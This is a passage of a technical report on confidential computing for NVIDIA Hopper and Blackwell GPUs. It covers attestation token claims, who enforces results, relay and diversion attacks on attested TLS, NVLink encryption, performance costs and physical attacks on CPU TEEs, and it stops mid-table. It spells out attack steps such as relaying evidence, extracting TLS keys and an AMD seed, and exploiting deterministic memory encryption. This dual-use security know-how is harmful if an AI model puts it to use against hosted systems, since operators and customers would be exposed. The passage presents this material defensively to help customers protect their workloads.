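NRAS returns its result as an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard format for statements about a device. NVIDIA encodes it as a JSON Web Token, a signed block of named values called claims. An overall token summarises the result, and a separate token for each GPU gives the details. The overall token contains a hash of each detailed token, which lets the customer detect whether one has been swapped for another.

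NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the claims in version 3.0, the current format. The table gives the most useful ones and a reasonable requirement for each.

| Claim | What it reports | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| x-nvidia-overall-att-result | The result for the whole request | true |
| eat_nonce | The nonce used in the check | The customer's own nonce |
| measres | Whether the measurements match the manifests | success |
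| x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match | Whether the certificate's FWID matches the report | true |
| x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status | Whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate | good, for the GPU and both manifests |
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version and x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | The installed versions | Versions on the customer's list |
| secboot | Whether secure boot is on | true |
| dbgstat | Whether debugging is available | disabled |
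| x-nvidia-attestation-warning | A warning about a manifest on hold | No warning |

The customer first has to check the token's signature and expiry time. Tokens are short-lived, and Intel's sample expires five minutes after issue. The customer should also choose the nonce, because a token with someone else's nonce could come from an earlier check. NRAS is meant to reject repeated nonces, but according to Nertney, each server instance stores only the nonces it has processed itself, for 24 hours. A repeated request could succeed if it reached a different instance.

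A policy should accept only the value that indicates a pass, such as "success" for measres. NVIDIA lists "success" and "fail" as the possible values of measres, but Intel's example of a failed check contains "comparison-fail". A policy that rejected only "fail" would accept that GPU if it checked nothing else. The GPU's certificates and report signature are valid in the same example, so checking only those would also miss the problem.

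The version 3.0 claims do not include the GPU's CC mode. NVIDIA's reference design includes a test in which the system must reject a GPU that is not in CC mode. Customers should run the same test on their own policy, because the documentation does not establish that a GPU in CC-Off would fail the other checks. Software in the CVM can also query the driver directly for the mode. Google Cloud tells its customers to do this with a command that should return "CC status: ON".

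### Who enforces the result

The sources disagree about whether the GPU waits for a successful check. On the H100, the driver and the GPU agree on session keys before GSP-RM starts, and the verifier runs later. Gu and colleagues write that, after a successful check, the user can choose to move the GPU to its "READY" state. NVIDIA's guide to its current attestation software confirms that the GPU is "not automatically marked Ready after attestation". The user or their management software has to mark it Ready before it can run workloads.

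Asad and Grunseid, by contrast, write in their 2026 study of Blackwell's speed that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. But this is a background remark, and they state that they did not audit security or measure attestation. NVIDIA's guide makes no exception for Blackwell, and the published procedure has no step in which a verifier sends the GPU a signed result to check. Software in the CVM therefore enforces the attestation result on the H100, and very probably on Blackwell too.

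An administrator sets the GPU to ready with a single command, which Google Cloud instructs customers to run in the virtual machine after every reboot. A carelessly written startup script could run the command without any attestation, and the GPU would start accepting work. The setting helps prevent accidental use, but it cannot protect against hostile software in the CVM.

A remote customer can enforce verification more strongly by withholding secrets. A company that rents an H100 can keep its model encrypted and release the key only after the CVM and the GPU both pass attestation. A hostile administrator could then still start the GPU without permission, but would not have the key to decrypt the model.

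### What a passing report does not cover

NVIDIA's term "driver measurements" is misleading. According to a reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, these measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The attestation report also covers the VBIOS and fuses, but not the driver's own code in the CVM. In the same thread, a user loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel driver and the GPU still passed attestation.

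The CPU's attestation has to cover that code instead, along with the rest of the CVM's software, including the operating system, CUDA and the program that serves the model. The user suggested dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against known hashes.

The GPU's report contains no measurement of the model or of the customer's GPU programs, so it stays the same if someone replaces the company's model with one that gives harmful answers. The company can prevent a replaced model from loading by including the original model's hash in the CVM's measured software and having that software check the model before loading it.

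The attestation report also describes the GPU only up to the moment of measurement, so it probably would not show a later firmware exploit or Rowhammer bit flip. The customer can repeat attestation with a new nonce to detect new revocations and changes to any settings that the GPU measures again, but this would not detect an exploit that left the recorded firmware hash unchanged.

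## Tying the evidence to the right machine and connection

Before sending a model to a rented H100, the customer checks the CPU's evidence for the CVM, the GPU's report, and the encrypted connection that will carry the data. All three can be genuine but belong to different machines. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that valid evidence and a valid server identity are not enough if they come from different endpoints. The customer needs a link between all three that a hostile host cannot fake.

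### Why a nonce does not prove location

A nonce shows that a GPU signed its report after the customer sent the challenge, but not where that GPU is. Suppose the customer's server contains GPU B, which would fail attestation, and the host has another server with GPU A, which would pass:

1. The customer sends the nonce 7f3a to the rented server.
2. The host intercepts the nonce and forwards it to GPU A.
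3. GPU A signs a report that contains 7f3a.
4. The host returns this report to the customer as if it came from GPU B.
5. The customer accepts the report and sends the model to the server with GPU B.

In a relay attack like this, the report is accurate but describes the wrong GPU. A strict time limit would not help much, because forwarding a message within a data centre usually takes less than a millisecond.

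A host can relay a CVM's evidence in the same way. In a diversion attack, the host instead sends the customer's whole connection to another server, which runs the expected software in a TEE that the attacker has already compromised. The evidence and the connection both belong to that server, not the one the customer meant to reach.

### Which links Hopper provides

| Link | What it connects | Whether Hopper provides it |
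|---|---|---|
| The GPU signs the key-exchange values | The GPU and the driver's session | Yes, through SPDM |
| The CPU's evidence contains a hash of the connection's key | The CVM and the customer's connection | No, but software in the CVM can add it |
| A composite token combines the CPU and GPU results | The two results | No, but Intel Trust Authority issues one |
| TDISP admits the GPU to the CVM's trusted area | The GPU and the CVM | No |

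The SPDM signature keeps out an impostor only if the driver traces the GPU's certificate back to NVIDIA's root key. Public accounts do not make clear how thoroughly the H100's driver checks this.

The attestation report contains the nonce and the measurements, but nothing derived from the session keys appears in the published descriptions of it. The driver therefore has to tie the report to the session. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GSP, so the host should not be able to forward a request for a report to another GPU. The relay to GPU A would then work mainly against a customer who accepts a GPU report without first verifying the CVM and the driver inside it.

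The CPU's evidence has a 64-byte field that software in the CVM can fill. The processor signs the contents without interpreting them. If the field holds a hash of the public key used for the customer's connection, the customer can check that software in that CVM put the hash there. The CVM can also include the GPU's report in the data it hashes.

A composite token shows that one service approved both the CPU's evidence and the GPU's. It does not prove that the GPU is attached to the CVM, even if both pieces of evidence contain the same nonce, because a host could have collected them from different machines. The customer still needs verified software in the CVM to request the GPU's report.

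TDISP would make the pairing less dependent on the driver. With TDISP, trusted firmware on the CPU side authenticates the device, locks its configuration and gives it access to the CVM's private memory. Hopper lacks TDISP, so its driver relies on bounce buffers.

### How researchers tested attested TLS

The customer's connection normally uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic. During the opening handshake, the client and server agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The server then signs the handshake with the private key that matches its certificate. Attested TLS adds evidence from a trusted execution environment (TEE).

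Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led several studies of whether this evidence really belongs to the connection. Sardar and Jones (2026), in *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, distinguish designs by when the server produces the evidence:

- Pre-handshake attestation produces it before the client connects. An attacker can replay the evidence or divert the connection.
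- Intra-handshake attestation produces it during the handshake. An attacker can relay the evidence or divert the connection.
- Post-handshake attestation produces it once the encrypted connection exists. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, listed no known attacks on it as of April.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports finding the diversion attack in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft internet standard. In both, the server sends TEE evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client checks what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. A single compromised TEE could therefore endanger every client of that software.

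A further study, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for relay attacks with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. ProVerif normally assumes that the attacker can read, block, change and forge network messages but cannot break the ciphers themselves. The researchers started from a version that already resisted diversion, so that any failure would be a separate problem. They tested this rule:

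if a client accepts evidence in a session with secret x, and the server produced that evidence in a session with secret y, then x = y

The small Diffie-Hellman example with starting values 3 and 17 shows how a relay breaks the rule. Without a relay, the client picks 10 and the server picks 7, so both compute the shared secret 15. In a relay, the attacker runs a separate exchange with each of them and picks 4 both times.

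| | Direct connection | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce in the evidence | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| Client's secret (x) | 15 | 16 |
| Genuine server's secret (y) | 15 | 4 |

The nonce is the same in both cases, so the client cannot use it to detect the attacker. The client could detect the attacker with a one-way hash of the server's secret, because it would compare a hash of 4 with a hash of 16 and find that they differ.

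The researchers defined three levels of binding, each of which implies the ones below it. At level 1, the evidence matches the Diffie-Hellman secret. At level 2, it matches the key that protects the client's handshake messages. At level 3, it matches the key that protects the client's actual data.

Level 3 probably can't be achieved during the handshake. The data key depends on all the handshake messages up to the server's last one, including the message that carries the evidence, so the evidence would have to include a value calculated from itself.

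### The seven binding values

The table lists what the researchers tried putting in the evidence. The systems come from their slides and from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises TLS.

| | Value in the evidence | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
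| 1 | The client's ordinary TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, earlier version |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | None named |
| 3 | The early exporter, calculated from the client's first message | None named |
| 4 | The server's public key | None named |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | None named |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
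| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | An earlier IETF draft |

None of the seven reached even level 1, and none contains a secret shared by the client and the server. The researchers propose a change to the server's handshake signature that would reach level 2.

If the evidence contains only a nonce, the attacker must be on the network between the client and a genuine server that will answer. The attacker forwards the client's nonce to the server, receives valid evidence, and presents it to the client in a separate handshake that uses the attacker's own key.

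If the evidence contains the server's public key, as in Contrast and Cocos AI, the attacker also needs the matching private key. The client expects the handshake to be signed with that private key, which a genuine CVM keeps in protected memory. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so an attacker would have to predict the key or extract it while the client waits.

### CVE-2026-33697 and its severity

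The official record, CVE Program's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks via extracted ephemeral TLS* (2026), covers only Cocos AI, a system that lets several parties run AI on their combined data. It confirms that the attacker must first extract the temporary TLS private key through physical access, a side channel or a transient execution attack (one that exploits instructions a processor runs in advance and then discards). The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The record listed no patch when it was published in March 2026, and CISA had seen no exploitation.

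The researchers found the same weakness in the Meta and Contrast systems, but the CVE record does not list them. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) gives the impression that the CVE covers them too.

People disagree about how serious the attack is, given that it requires a private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving who owns a machine, argues that under its assumptions the key can leak only through a physical attack. The IETF draft maintains that intra-handshake attestation fails even without physical access. It points out that a key is also exposed if someone outside the CVM supplies it, or if a faulty random number generator makes it predictable. AMD's Zen 5 processors had a random number generator flaw of this kind, though the draft acknowledges that this does not show that any particular system is broken.

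The draft also compares the score of 7.5 with lower scores for other TEE attacks and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. This comparison is not very informative, because WireTap, for example, defeated a CPU TEE but has no score.

### How vendors and the IETF responded

The makers of Cocos AI accepted the analysis. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, says their protocol's security "reduces entirely to this single assumption", meaning that the private key stays in the TEE. It also argues that breaking a TEE's memory isolation is difficult on current, properly configured hardware. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, later announced a redesign that reaches level 2. Even a sound design can fail if the code that checks the evidence is flawed. In August 2026 the project published two more advisories, each with a score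 of 9.1, and one describes a verifier for AMD machines that could accept evidence with an empty or missing binding field.

In July, Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast, its software for running containers in CVMs. In late September, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) reported a CVE affecting all versions before 1.16.0. The researchers' draft from earlier in September still listed Contrast as vulnerable, so customers should use 1.16.0 or later and ask which binding that release has.

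Meta's Private Processing runs AI on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed it without using formal methods and had not found the relay attack. Meta last updated the system's white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), on 20 October 2026. The researchers' draft is older, so its conclusion about Meta may be out of date.

The IETF formed a working group on attested connections, called SEAT, in October 2025. According to Sardar's slides, it is the first IETF group whose charter requires formal analysis. One vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026. In their own draft, the researchers urge developers to move to post-handshake attestation, as the company Privasys did in September. That draft is a working document without formal IETF approval. Sardar is also an author of a competing post-handshake proposal. Another group's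 proposal still combines evidence during the handshake with later checks. Sardar's side argues that the later checks make the earlier ones unnecessary.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the research broke one way of attaching evidence to a connection, not the hardware's attestation. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the ProVerif results support this reading.

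### What the operator of the rented H100 would need

The operator controls the network and can run the same CVM software on other servers. That is enough to relay evidence if the customer's software links it to the connection with only a nonce. If the evidence includes the server's public key, the operator must also extract the private key from the CVM.

To carry out a diversion, the operator needs one compromised TEE that can still produce acceptable evidence. According to the blog post *Move fast, make shit*, the cloud provider schedules the jobs, so it can easily send a chosen target to the compromised machine. Compromising a CPU TEE has also been done in practice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged Intel TDX evidence with a small device on the memory bus.

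To fake the GPU as well, the operator would need a stolen GPU identity or attestation key, or control of the software in the CVM. With forged CPU evidence, the operator could claim that the CVM's software was intact and relay a report from any genuine H100.

### Checks a customer can add

The most useful change is to repeat attestation after the TLS handshake and send no secrets until it succeeds. The client sends a new nonce over the encrypted connection. The CVM hashes the nonce with a value derived from the session's secret and puts the hash in the CPU's evidence. Even an attacker with the TLS private key could not relay this evidence, because the genuine CVM would use the secret from its own session, not the client's. The method does not stop an attacker who can forge CPU evidence.

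Post-handshake attestation is harder to deploy in some settings. Sardar and Jones note that browsers do not give web pages access to the session values it needs. Many services also use proxies that end the TLS connection before it reaches the CVM. Post-handshake attestation suits a company that controls both the client software and the program in the CVM.

The company can also:

- Put a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's evidence, and accept that report only from a CVM whose driver and verifier match known measurements.
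- Require an ordinary TLS certificate for its own domain as well as the evidence. This makes diversion harder, provided that the operator cannot obtain such a certificate or its private key.
- Record the identities of the CPU and GPU, and refuse to continue if they change without notice. This would catch a later diversion but not one that was in place from the start.
- Ask for proof that the machine belongs to the expected organisation, as *TEE Anchor* proposes. This could expose a diversion to an outsider's server, but not one to a compromised machine that the provider itself owns.

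A list of approved chips has a similar weakness. The IETF draft raises the question of how a customer would learn which chip identities are legitimate, and for a rented H100 the obvious source is the operator.

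## Several GPUs, newer generations and the cost in speed

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. Its owner has to split it across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results for every token. On NVIDIA's server boards, this traffic crosses NVLink, a fast direct connection between GPUs, and passes through switch chips called NVSwitches. The protections for a single GPU do not cover NVLink, and each generation since Hopper has handled it differently.

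### Protected PCIe on Hopper

In ordinary CC mode, a CVM can have only one Hopper GPU. For larger models, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one CVM all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches on an HGX Hopper board. Data still passes between the CVM and each GPU through encrypted bounce buffers, but the GPUs send each other plaintext over NVLink.

The host cannot assign one of the GPUs or switches to another virtual machine while the CVM has them, so the host's software should have no route to this traffic. Someone with physical access might still tap the connections on the board and record intermediate results, which depend on users' prompts. NVIDIA lists PCIe and DDR memory, but not NVLink, as examples in its goal of resisting interposers. The switches also handle plaintext in this mode, so a flaw in them, such as the debugging flaw in the LS10 switch chip, matters more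 than it would if the GPUs encrypted their traffic.

According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled boards with eight GPUs, and programs can use only NVIDIA's NCCL library for communication between GPUs. Protected PCIe also cannot replace its encryption keys during a session, so the customer has to restart the CVM to get new ones.

According to the same notes, an application will crash if a copy engine runs out of IVs. This supports the idea that part of each IV identifies the channel, since a full 96-bit counter would never run out in practice.

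### NVLink encryption on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware in NVLink. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* states that performance "will not degrade" because this hardware works at nearly the full speed of the link.

In Asad and Grunseid's tests of four B200s, encryption reduced bandwidth by about 11 percent when the copy engines moved the data and 18 percent when the compute engines did. A small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They report a 10 percent loss for NCCL's all-reduce, which adds up results from every GPU, but their own figures show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is 16 percent.

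NVIDIA released multi-GPU confidential computing for the B200 well after the chip itself. In August 2025, a confidential VM could still have only one B200. A forum user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption.

### TDISP and IDE

Blackwell can also, in principle, do without the bounce buffer. With TDISP, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly, and IDE encrypts the PCIe traffic in hardware at each end of the link. The CPU then no longer has to encrypt the data in software and copy it to shared memory before a transfer.

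Nertney and Mandakolathur write that direct access requires both the CPU and the GPU to support TDISP and IDE, and any PCIe switch between them to let IDE traffic through. They describe direct access as an alternative for Blackwell in one passage and as something for "the future" in another.

Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their combination of B200s and an Intel Xeon 6 processor. The release notes for driver 590 still describe bounce buffers. Customers should therefore treat TDISP on Blackwell as an announced feature until NVIDIA names a supported combination of CPU, GPU, firmware and driver.

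### What is available in late 2026

The table draws on NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for running confidential containers, and on NVIDIA's release notes.

| Product | GPUs in one CVM | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe | 1 | Encrypted, bounce buffer | None |
| HGX H100 and H200 | 1, or 8 with Protected PCIe | Encrypted, bounce buffer | Plaintext |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | 1 | Encrypted, bounce buffer | None |
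| HGX B200 and B300 | 1, or up to 8 | Encrypted, bounce buffer | Encrypted |

These GPUs need a suitable CPU for confidential computing. For confidential containers, NVIDIA lists AMD's Milan and Genoa generations and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. NVIDIA also requires the operator to assign every GPU on the server to the same virtual machine. This seems to apply only to the container software, because the August 2025 release notes allow several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU.

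A server maker's tested configuration may be older than the current security minimum. *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* (Hailu, 2026) lists HGX firmware 1.7.0 as the tested version for an Intel-based Hopper server. That version has the VBIOS debugging flaw CVE-2025-23301, and NVIDIA had already raised its minimum to 1.8.0. The AMD-based server in the same guide uses 1.8.1.

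The next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain covering 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them, and says it runs at nearly the speed of an unencrypted system. The rack is "now in full production", according to NVIDIA's product page. Its NVLink encryption has to handle more data, since each GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, twice as much as Blackwell, by VentureBeat's comparison.

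NVIDIA's overview does not explain whether several customers can share a rack securely or how the parts of the rack authenticate each other. No independent speed measurements of Rubin in CC mode appear to be public.

NVIDIA now also offers confidential bare metal, in which a customer runs a whole server without a CVM. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the infrastructure owner remains outside the trust boundary, while the customer's host software and administrators are inside it. This suits an AI company that leases entire machines, but it does not protect against the company's own administrators.

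### Whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM

The H100 keeps plaintext in its HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts its HBM. They did not test the B100, because no cloud provider offered it with confidential computing at the time.

NVIDIA's documents, however, suggest that the B200 does not encrypt its HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, updated for Blackwell in August 2025, covers NVLink encryption and TDISP but does not list HBM encryption. The release notes from the same month provide stronger evidence. They state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips, but do not state this for the B200. The difference makes sense because the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips sit on the circuit board, outside the GPU's package.

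Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the system encrypts includes PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink, not HBM. Blackwell's data-centre GPUs probably do not encrypt HBM. NVIDIA has not explicitly ruled out HBM encryption, so a customer who needs it should ask for written confirmation for the exact model.

With unencrypted HBM, only the firewalls and the package protect the weights and prompts. An attacker who gets past either one, through a firmware flaw or by probing the memory, can read them. Encryption would also let the GPU make a previous customer's data unreadable by discarding the key instead of erasing the memory.

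### Where the time goes

Confidential computing barely slows calculations inside the GPU. Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The delays occur when data or commands enter the GPU.

The CPU has to encrypt everything it sends to the GPU. On Asad and Grunseid's server, one CPU core did this work for each GPU, which limited large copies to about 10 gigabytes per second. Using more threads did not help, and with 16 threads the rate fell to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Small copies are slower still, because preparing the cipher takes 3 to 6 microseconds regardless of size.

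Extra copying and waiting also slow programs down in CC mode. Programs normally speed up transfers by pinning CPU memory, or fixing it in place, so that the GPU can fetch data directly. CC mode does not allow this, so the data must go through the bounce buffer. Transfers that would normally run in the background can also make the program wait. A language-model server usually starts calculating the next token while it copies the last one back to the CPU, but in CC mode the GPU may sit idle until the copy finishes.

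Launch latency is the time it takes to start a piece of work on the GPU. On a B200, it was 3.5 microseconds with CC mode off and 15.7 microseconds with it on. Asad and Grunseid call this difference of about 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per launch in a setup with eight GPUs.

### A worked example

Suppose a server loads Llama 3.1 8B, a language model of 16.07 gigabytes, onto a B200. Asad and Grunseid measured copies to the GPU at 51.6 gigabytes per second without CC mode and about 10 with it:

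16.07 ÷ 51.6 = 0.3 seconds

16.07 ÷ 10 = 1.6 seconds

Loading takes 1.3 seconds longer in CC mode. This adds less than 0.04 percent if the server then runs for an hour, but 13 percent to each cycle if it loads a different model of this size every 10 seconds. Elsewhere in their paper, Asad and Grunseid give a lower CC-mode rate of 3.5 gigabytes per second without explaining the difference. At that rate, loading would take 4.6 seconds and each cycle would be 43 percent longer.

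Launches follow the same pattern. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model answering eight requests at once, each step took 4.51 milliseconds without CC mode and 6.79 with it. The extra 2.28 milliseconds is about what 185 launches would add at 12 microseconds each. That delay makes a 4.51-millisecond step 50 percent longer, but it would add only 5 percent to a 45-millisecond step. Steps take longer with larger models and larger batches (groups of requests that the GPU processes together), so these usually lose a smaller share of their speed.

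Software can also reduce the number of launches. A CUDA graph records a series of operations so that the driver can start them all with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, CC mode made each step take 2.4 times as long without a graph and 4 percent longer with one.

### Measurements on Hopper and Blackwell

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of language models on the H100 and H200. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 from Azure and varied the batch size and input length. Both studies kept a single model in GPU memory. For *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues switched between three models on one H100, so the server had to reload them repeatedly.

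On Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid compared unmodified and patched versions of SGLang, a program for serving language models. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a blog post from July 2026, reports tests with a tuned version of the same program. The table shows how much CC mode reduced throughput (work completed per second) in each study.

| Study | GPU | Workload | Throughput lost |
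|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 NVL | Llama 3.1 8B, batch size 1 | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 NVL | Llama 3.1 70B in 4-bit form, batch size 1 | About 0% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 NVL | Llama 2 7B, various batch sizes | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 80 GB | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters, swapped in and out, various batch sizes | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
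| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), patched SGLang, 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned SGLang, 4–256 requests at once | 1–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX PRO 6000 | Language-model serving | 13–27% |

Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report 45 to 70 percent more throughput without CC mode. The table gives the equivalent loss with CC mode on.

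### Why the figures differ

The worst Hopper result comes from loading models. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found that once a model was in memory, the H100 processed requests equally fast with and without CC mode. Even without CC mode, the GPU spent less than half of its time answering requests, because reloading models took up most of the rest. When requests had to finish within 40 seconds, the server met the deadline for about 70 percent of them without CC mode and 50 percent with it. PipeLLM, which encrypts data before a program requests it, is designed to reduce such delays.

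The best Hopper result also calls for caution because Zhu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model produced only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. A delay of a few milliseconds would hardly show at that speed, but it could be significant on a faster server. The H200 produced 4.1 tokens per second with the same model and lost 2.3 percent.

Faster hardware can therefore increase the percentage of speed lost. Average losses were below 9 percent in the 2024 Hopper benchmark and 13 to 27 percent in the 2026 Blackwell study, both of which Hang Yin worked on. The studies used different software and workloads, so they do not isolate the effect of the GPU. But Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to the connection between the CVM and the GPU, which would take up a larger share of the time as the GPU got faster.

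Serving software explains most of the range on a single B200. The patches that Asad and Grunseid used move the copying of each token to a separate thread, so the GPU no longer waits for it. Comparing their two rows in the table overstates the benefit somewhat, because the patched test used a much larger model, which would have lost less speed anyway. They also report better evidence that the patches work. On a single GPU, the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without CC mode.

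On several GPUs, the slowdown depends on how much the GPUs communicate. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, it fell from 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens to 1 percent for answers of 2,048. Reading the prompt requires a large exchange over NVLink, and a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the usual slowdown to 1.5 percent and kept 94 percent of the throughput, so a customer whose model fits on four may have little reason to rent eight.

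Training involves more communication. Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, and CC mode made each step 13 percent longer with 16-bit numbers and 24 percent longer with an 8-bit format. Tinfoil (2026), a company that tested confidential training and inference on Blackwell, reports a larger drop in training throughput, of 18 to 32 percent. Different training software may account for some of the gap.

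The reported slowdown also depends on the measure, since a step that takes 50 percent longer reduces throughput by 33 percent. Tinfoil measured the time between tokens, which rose by about 1 percent with well-adapted software and by more than 100 percent in some tests with few simultaneous requests. Zhu and colleagues found that users of the two smaller models waited 18 to 26 percent longer for the first token, although throughput fell by less than 9 percent.

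NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 98%" of normal performance reflects its better results. Only two of the 14 combinations of load and input length in its table lost 2 percent or less, and the median loss was 3.5 percent. NVIDIA says it measured the time to the first token but doesn't report it in the table. It also switched off an SGLang option for communication between GPUs in the unprotected baseline, which may have slowed that server.

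The company renting one H100 avoids two of the largest slowdowns, since it loads its model once and has no NVLink traffic. The Hopper studies suggest it would lose less than 10 percent of its throughput. However, they used versions of vLLM from 2024 and 2025, and newer serving software may rely more on background copying. The company should test its own model with confidential computing on and off, and reboot before each run. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16 percent loss on a workload that actually lost 2 percent, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state.

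A small model with few users may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared rental prices for running Llama 2 7B and found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU protected by Intel TDX. The CPU's price advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, or at smaller batches when the prompts were longer. Running the model on the CPU also keeps the weights in encrypted memory.

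## Physical attacks and the parties that must be trusted

The easiest way to attack a confidential H100 is probably through the CPU next to it. The model and the prompts are in the CVM before they reach the GPU, and the driver in the CVM has the session keys, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection doesn't need to break the GPU's. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of flaws in Intel TDX and AMD SEV. Installing firmware and microcode updates promptly addresses many such flaws, but updates can't fix some of the weaknesses that researchers have exploited since 2025.

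### A CPU break that needs only software

Each AMD server CPU contains a secret seed. The CPU combines the seed with its firmware version to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. An attacker with the seed can calculate the signing key for any firmware version, so a machine with old or altered firmware can pass as fully updated.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted this seed from EPYC Milan processors without touching the hardware. The researchers ran their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, the CPU's built-in security processor, by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts firmware. They then used weak access controls in the fuse controller to read the seed.

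Milan is one of the four CPU generations that NVIDIA lists for running confidential containers with its GPUs. A firmware update could not change a seed that someone has already extracted, and the customer cannot tell whether the operator extracted it before renting out the machine. A customer with a valuable model should refuse a server with a Milan CPU.

### How repeated ciphertext gives data away

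Physical attacks on CPUs usually target the memory modules. An interposer between a module and its slot can record all traffic between them, but the CPU encrypts a CVM's memory, so the recording contains only addresses and ciphertext. However, server CPUs use deterministic encryption, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

In a toy cipher, each value is a single digit, and the CPU encrypts it by multiplying by 3, adding the address and keeping the last digit. A safer version also adds a counter that goes up by one with every write.

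| Write | Address | Value | Ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Without the counter, writes 1 and 3 have the same ciphertext, so an observer who knows that the first value was 7 also knows the third, without the key. Write 4 also stores a 7, but its ciphertext differs because its address is different. This doesn't help when a program reuses an address. With the counter, no ciphertext repeats at address 2.

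Intel's older SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel switched to deterministic encryption to support up to a terabyte on servers, giving up integrity and replay protection in the process. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes the same trend across the industry, with chip makers accepting less resistance to physical attacks in return for speed and leaving cloud providers responsible for guarding the hardware.

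### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

In September and October 2025, two research groups showed that an attacker can exploit this cheaply. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and a group from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
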